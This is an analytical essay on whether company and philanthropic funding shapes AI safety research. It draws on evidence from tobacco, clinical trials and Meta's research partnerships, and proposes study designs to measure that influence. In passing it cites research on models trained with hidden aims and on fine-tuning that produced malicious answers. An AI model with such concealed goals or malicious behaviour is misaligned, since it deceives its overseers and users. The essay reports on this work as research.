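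Embedded evaluators at AI companies could face the same difficulty as the election researchers. A company might, for good reasons, tighten its filters during an assessment and loosen them afterwards. An evaluator could ask for a dated record of every change to the system during the test, and for a promise to report later changes that would affect the conclusion. Researchers can check such a record against the behaviour of a released model, but they would mostly have to trust it if the model is unreleased.

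### Social Science One and CrowdTangle

Social Science One, another of Meta's projects with outside researchers, shows what can happen when a company isn't obliged to provide data. It began in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' information. Its academics waited almost two years for the main dataset. They had written several papers before they learned that it was missing nearly half of the users it should have covered for political research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no indication that the delay or the omission was deliberate. But the academics had no other data to check the dataset against, so they couldn't easily have spotted the error themselves.

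In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading. Meta replaced it with a content library that researchers must apply to access. The library includes some information that CrowdTangle lacked, but most journalists can't use it, and people who had built their work around CrowdTangle had no say in the decision.

### Safeguards a sponsor could not withdraw

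The four cases differ most in who could remove a protection once it became inconvenient.

| Safeguard | What happened | What kept it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | More accurate reporting of failed trials, but industry-only trials still favour sponsors more often | Journal rules and law |
| Tobacco council's academic board | Respectable grants on a narrow range of questions | Agreement of the companies, whose lawyers went around it |
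| HEI's joint funding and separate review | Confirmed a finding that industry groups had disputed | Many sponsors with opposing interests |
| Meta's advance registration and academic control of text | Papers appeared, but early reviewers lacked an important fact | An agreement that Meta chose to offer |
| Meta's data-sharing tools | Delay, missing data and a closure | Meta's goodwill |

Only trial registration has before-and-after figures, and even those can't fully separate its effect from other changes. The evidence for HEI's design is one important case and a long record of publishing. This is weaker evidence than a measured effect, but an AI funder could reasonably give it some weight because the reanalysis reached a conclusion that directly conflicted with the sponsors' financial interests.

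HEI also depends partly on its sponsors' goodwill. Carmakers contribute voluntarily, and the EPA can reduce its grants, as it has done. But a sponsor that leaves can't withdraw a report HEI has already commissioned, and its departure would be visible in the published accounts. Meta, by contrast, could reject an experimental design before the study began, when there was nothing for the public to notice.

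The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to social media data, so that they don't need a platform's permission. Under its Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms to study certain risks to society, and since October 2025 this has included data that isn't public. A national regulator decides who qualifies, so a platform can't reserve access for academics it already knows. But the platform still prepares the data, so an error like the one in Social Science One could go unnoticed unless a regulator audits what the platform sends.

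## Whether company money shapes what safety research studies

People who say company money distorts AI safety research may mean that it changes the results, the topics studied, or who stays in the field. On the last view, researchers whose work appeals to companies are more likely to stay because they find it easier to get jobs, students and computing power. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often cite evidence for one as if it proved another.

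### Results

In medicine, company-sponsored trials favour the company's product more often than independent trials do. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI safety research has a similar bias. Doing so would mean collecting company-funded and independent tests of the same models and comparing their conclusions.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) marks with an asterisk any reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has more than half of its authors at such a company. These marks provide some of the data needed to study company influence, since a researcher could compare what marked and unmarked papers conclude about the same risk. But the comparison would count both a professor who runs a laboratory on OpenAI grants and a paper with two university authors and two from Google as independent.

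Funding statements reveal little about a sponsor's effect on results. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks. According to the funding statement, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence data collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting. The statement also says that two MIT research groups connected with the study receive money from some of the organisations in its sample, and that those organisations had no influence on any stage. Few papers disclose this much, but readers still can't tell whether the bank's review changed anything. This matters because drug companies have often got the result they wanted through a trial's design alone.

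For AI, the evidence on results therefore consists of individual cases. One is METR's criticism of the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, but Anthropic wrote that report itself, so the case provides little evidence about outsiders who take Anthropic's money.

### Topics

Critics often cite *The Grey Hoodie Project*, in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that 125 of 148 computer science professors at four universities had received company money at some point, as a grant, a student award or pay.

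The share of professors with direct company funding was 58 per cent both in AI ethics and across AI as a whole, so companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general without singling out the ethicists who judge them. However, the Abdallas couldn't classify the direct funding of 118 of the 267 professors they looked up. They also did not record what any professor studied or concluded, so their figures measure exposure to company money but can't show whether it had an effect.

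"The Grey Hoodie Project" argues that company money affects academic research by comparing technology companies with tobacco companies. It identifies four benefits that cigarette makers sought from funding universities: a better public image, influence over university decisions, influence over scientists' questions, and a supply of sympathetic academics. It then gives similar cases from technology. From 2015 to 2019, for instance, all but one of the ethics-related workshops at NeurIPS had an organiser with ties to a large technology company, and heads of AI at big banks ran the exception. Its main example of influence over research questions is a set of leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone".

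The Abdallas acknowledge the weaknesses of this comparison. Lawsuits revealed what tobacco executives intended, but nobody has comparable documents from technology companies, so the Abdallas don't claim that these companies mean to influence academia. They accept that most people think technology has done more good than harm. They also chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because colleagues kept telling them that peer review was enough protection. Provoking readers may be a good way to start an argument, but looking for parallels can't measure how much the two industries differ.

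In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent were about better ways of training models on human feedback, and 24 per cent were about understanding models' inner workings. Only one involved deliberately building a misaligned model to study it. None dealt specifically with controlling a model that might be misaligned, or with safety when AI systems interact with each other.

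Delaney and colleagues attribute the pattern to three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback fits all three fairly well. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much better products. However, the study doesn't compare company papers with university papers, so it can't show whether the companies were unusual or the whole field was working on the same things. It also leaves out research that companies kept private.

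The companies' interests have since widened. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to build misaligned models for study. But Anthropic later published several papers about models it had trained to have hidden aims, although that work has no obvious commercial use.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies and six American universities. A language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. Company research was increasingly about alignment and testing, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came largely from universities.

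Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as "misinformation" and "hallucinations". Papers with these words made up 4 per cent of the companies' output and 6 per cent of the universities'. By this measure, universities neglected these risks almost as much as the companies, whose neglect Strauss and colleagues call severe.

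The gap also varies by subject. Each rate below is a group's paper count from Strauss and colleagues divided by that group's total output on generative AI. Shared papers are split between institutions.

| Subject of the keywords | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Share that counted as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5.2 | 14.8 | 38% |
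| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 15.7 | 7.8 | 55% |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 | 18% |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4.6 | 4.2 | 85% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 3.9 | 4.5 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 | 94% |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and the two wrote about audits and persuasion at similar rates. Universities wrote more about medicine, finance and misinformation, which account for most of the gap. The medical and financial papers were mostly not safety research, and universities with medical and business schools would naturally produce more of them. The difference on misinformation is harder to dismiss, because universities wrote about it nearly three times as often as companies did.

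Many of these rates are based on fewer than ten company papers. The keyword search would also miss a study of people's attachment to chatbots if its abstract didn't use a word such as "addictive". Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, although these discuss risks such as persuasion. The data stop in early 2025, and companies have since published more on how people use their products.

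A more serious problem is that the universities are a poor control group. Three of the six, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, are among the four where the Abdallas found company ties to be so common. The gap between companies and universities would be small if company money had pushed both towards the same topics, but it would also be small if the money had no effect, so comparing the two groups can't show which happened.

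One way round this is to sort papers by their authors' ties to companies instead of by their authors' employers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) did this for 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half had an author with a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Grouping papers that cited the same earlier work produced five topics. Papers with ties were about as common in three of these (mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks) as in the whole collection, but they were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves behave.

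Critics would predict roughly this pattern, because research on why people share false headlines focuses on users, while research on platform dynamics is closer to the product. But Meta might have become interested in a researcher because they were already running headline experiments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they can't definitively show that industry money changed what anyone studied.

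Researchers also have reasons unrelated to companies for preferring technical topics. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, mainly to find out why so few studies in the field involve human participants. Respondents rated lack of time as the largest obstacle and lack of money as the second largest. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had lost the grant for a $300,000 study of people using AI. Some researchers may avoid studying how chatbots affect their users because they can't afford to.

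Researchers' training and habits also shape what they study. Technical researchers in the survey valued studies of people less than social scientists did. One doctoral student described trying to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the work look like ordinary AI research to satisfy an adviser. Casper and colleagues add that benchmarks guide much of AI research, so effects on society that are hard to score get less attention.

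Funders can reinforce these preferences. Bo and colleagues criticise OpenAI's Superalignment grants and the government-led Alignment Project for concentrating on technical work, which they think discourages people from writing other proposals. Several interviewees also distrusted company research, and a policy manager at a nonprofit complained that people believe the laboratories because they employ the best scientists. But only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, and most participants came through a single conference. The survey's list of obstacles didn't include company pressure, so the responses can't show how common it is.

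### Who stays in the field

A company can change what a field studies, even if every researcher works on the topic they prefer, by funding some of them to train more successors. Suppose that 50 researchers study models before release and 50 study harms afterwards. Each researcher in the second group trains one successor, while company grants let those in the first group train 1.5 on average. After one academic generation, 60 per cent of the field works on models before release, and after three generations 77 per cent does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues called this process industrial selection in their 2025 article.

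If AI researchers respond to funding as medical scientists do, a company would find it easier to keep researchers whose work already suits it than to get others to change what they study. Kyle Myers (2020) found that when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for particular topics, it took a lot of money to move scientists even slightly from their usual work. Yang Wang and colleagues (2019) compared junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant. Many of those who missed left the NIH grant system permanently, although those who persisted later did better than the winners.

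In social media research, companies have supported a small group of researchers for a long time. In the 2026 study, 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had a tie to a company, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company support. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie, as did about a third of the academics who had edited the papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that roughly 80 per cent of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie.

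That last figure is reliable only if anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who let the journals name them. Prolific authors may also have more company ties simply because they have more co-authors, since the study counted co-writing a paper with a company employee as a tie. Good researchers also tend to attract both grants and publications. But public records showed only 14 per cent of the years of company funding that editors listed on their CVs, so the study probably missed many ties. It also covers only published researchers, so it can't show whether researchers without company support gave up.

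Citations help researchers get hired and promoted, and company-funded papers receive more of them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to work out who funded each one. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for those with no declared funding.

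Funding may explain little of this difference in citations, because companies can choose researchers who are already well known, and they release software and data that many papers cite. The paper reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and treats this as 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2 per cent.

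The paper's title also mentions "greater insularity" and a "larger recency bias", but the evidence for these is weaker. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than average. Publicly funded papers and papers without funding had an even stronger tendency to cite their own groups, so company-funded research was the least insular of the three by this measure. The work cited in company-funded papers was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years in papers without funding, a difference of about three months.

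The citation data don't show much about safety researchers today, because they end in 2022 and cover AI in general. They also omit NeurIPS and record only the funding that authors chose to acknowledge, so a paper by Google's own staff could count as having no funding.

The best-known departure is Timnit Gebru's. She led an ethics team at Google until December 2020, when they fell out over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru then founded a research institute with money from foundations and continued to criticise the industry. By contrast, a doctoral student who gave up after failing to find a funder would have attracted no publicity and would be missing from any study based on published papers.

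### What critics and defenders argue

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who later became president of the Signal Foundation, made an influential version of the critics' case in her 2021 essay "The Steep Cost of Capture". She argued that academics who wanted to work on the most advanced systems depended on the few companies with enough data and computing power, which gave those companies influence over what anyone could learn about AI. On this view, a contract that protects a professor's right to publish doesn't solve the problem, because the dependence affects which questions the professor can study.

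Chesterman and Loy share some of this concern. They think universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and should instead focus on judging the quality of research, checking whether others can reproduce it, and acting as a counterweight to private interests.

Whittaker's argument could explain why university and company research look so similar in the figures from Strauss and colleagues. But it would be hard to disprove if a large gap counted as evidence of company bias and a small one as evidence that companies had captured universities. A fairer test would be to compare academics in the same discipline who differ mainly in how much they need company models, to see whether they choose different questions.

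Defenders of company funding reply that companies pay for alignment research because the problem is serious and their own staff understand it best. Strauss and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. A company that only wanted to look responsible could probably have published less safety research.

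Defenders can also point to findings that embarrassed the companies. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to discover the link between insecure code and malicious answers, and METR criticised Anthropic while relying on it for access. These cases show that dependence doesn't always silence people. Critics could answer that a finding about a misbehaving model creates demand for more alignment research, which companies are happy to do, whereas a finding that chatbots make lonely people lonelier would be a reason to sell less of the product. Studies of the second kind by company-funded researchers would test this best, but the evidence so far doesn't show how many there are.

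The last argument for accepting the money is that refusing it would leave less research. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, for example, was enough for about 12 extra projects. How much losing them would matter depends on whether someone else would have funded them and on what they studied. It would be a real loss if they studied a neglected problem, but it would matter less if companies were already working on that problem. In that case, the extra projects could also make the field look broader than it was.

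The Abdallas lean towards refusing company money. They quote a proposal to eliminate or severely limit ties between companies and academics, but ask universities to discuss what conditions they should attach to the money. Setting conditions is a more realistic aim in AI than in tobacco research, because AI researchers are more likely to need a company's help than scientists who can buy a cigarette and study it.

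### Philanthropic money

Some people think large charitable donors shape the research agenda at least as much as companies do. The largest such donor in AI safety is probably Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research and listed 21 areas that interested it. Its later grant to Resolution could be worth more than 20 times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project.

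Philanthropists also supported alignment research years before companies had much commercial reason to. Open Philanthropy helped set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Strauss and colleagues attribute the emphasis on alignment and testing partly to commercial incentives and partly to a school of thought concerned with human extinction. They say this school of thought spread through the companies and then into academia through centres like Berkeley's. If they are right, some of the agenda that critics blame on companies may have originated outside them.

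Coefficient Giving also has close links to the industry. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its leader at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company himself in 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although he has reportedly since moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. A researcher who turned down Anthropic's money and accepted Coefficient Giving's would still be taking money from a funder with close personal ties to Anthropic.

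The two kinds of funder still have different interests. Coefficient Giving has no model to sell, and it has paid for a good deal of work on how governments could regulate AI, even though regulation might cost the companies money. But a few of its staff make decisions that affect many careers, and a topic they consider unpromising may struggle to get funding even if no company objects to it. An interviewee in Bo and colleagues' study complained that a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together still leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

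Critics of the industry have donors too. Strauss and colleagues received support from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Omidyar Network, which has campaigned against the power of large technology companies. This doesn't make their paper counts wrong, but readers who discount company-funded work because of who paid for it should be equally suspicious of this work. When a campaign group criticised Google's funding of academics, Google pointed out that its rival Oracle had funded the group. The Abdallas observe that Google was conceding that funders can influence research.

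Nobody can yet say whether philanthropists or companies have had more influence. Gnewuch and Ruas group charities with governments, and the other studies of research topics don't separate philanthropic money from other funding.

### Comparing winners with near misses

All these studies are hard to interpret because companies choose whom to fund. If funded researchers write differently from others, the money may have changed them, or the company may have picked people who already wrote that way. A better study would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. Reviewers can usually tell an excellent proposal from a poor one, but which proposals fall just above or just below the cutoff is often mostly luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

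The researchers would need the funder's scores for every applicant, including those it rejected. They would collect each applicant's papers from, say, three years before the decision to five years after it, and remove names and acknowledgements. Reviewers who didn't know which applicants got funding would then record whether each paper dealt with a model before release or with its effects afterwards, and whether its conclusions would please or embarrass the funder.

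Suppose that papers on harms after release made up 30 per cent of both groups' work before the decision, then fell to 20 per cent of the winners' work and 28 per cent of the near misses'. The near misses' 2-point fall may have happened because the whole field was changing. Subtracting it from the winners' 10-point fall gives the estimated effect of the grant, a fall of 8 points.

Part of that fall would be trivial, because winners have to carry out the project they proposed. The researchers should therefore count papers from the funded project separately and look at what winners study after the grant ends. If winners stay with the funder's questions instead of returning to their old ones, the money did more than pay for a project, because it changed their agenda for longer than the grant lasted.

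The most revealing test of whether funding affects conclusions would compare what grant winners write about rival companies. Winners of a Google grant might become less critical of AI in general because they had learned more about it. If they became less critical of Google's models but not of OpenAI's, greater knowledge of AI wouldn't explain the difference. The researchers should also follow applicants who stop publishing and find out whether they took a company job, moved to another subject or left research, since this is the only way to measure who stays.

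The main practical problem is sample size. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 teams and funded 60, so there might be about 20 teams with similar scores on each side of the funding cutoff. With groups that small and one yes-or-no outcome per team, a study would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30 to 70 per cent in the share of teams with that outcome. Detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent would require about 350 teams on each side. Comparing each team with its own earlier work would reduce the number needed somewhat, but researchers would still have to combine data from many programmes, including those that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves.

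Even a large study comparing funded researchers with applicants who were narrowly rejected would miss some of the influence. Both groups would have already adjusted their plans to appeal to the company before it decided. Rejected applicants might then get money from another AI company, or move closer to the funder's interests in the hope of winning next time, and either would make the groups look more alike. The study would also leave out people who never applied.

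A funder could get a cleaner comparison with a lottery. Reviewers would reject weak proposals and accept outstanding ones, then choose the remaining winners at random from the rest. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded small grants in roughly this way since 2022. A lottery would also stop a company donor from favouring any applicant in the draw. Companies might object that they would sometimes fund the less useful of two projects, but proposals should only enter the draw together if reviewers can't reliably tell which is more useful.
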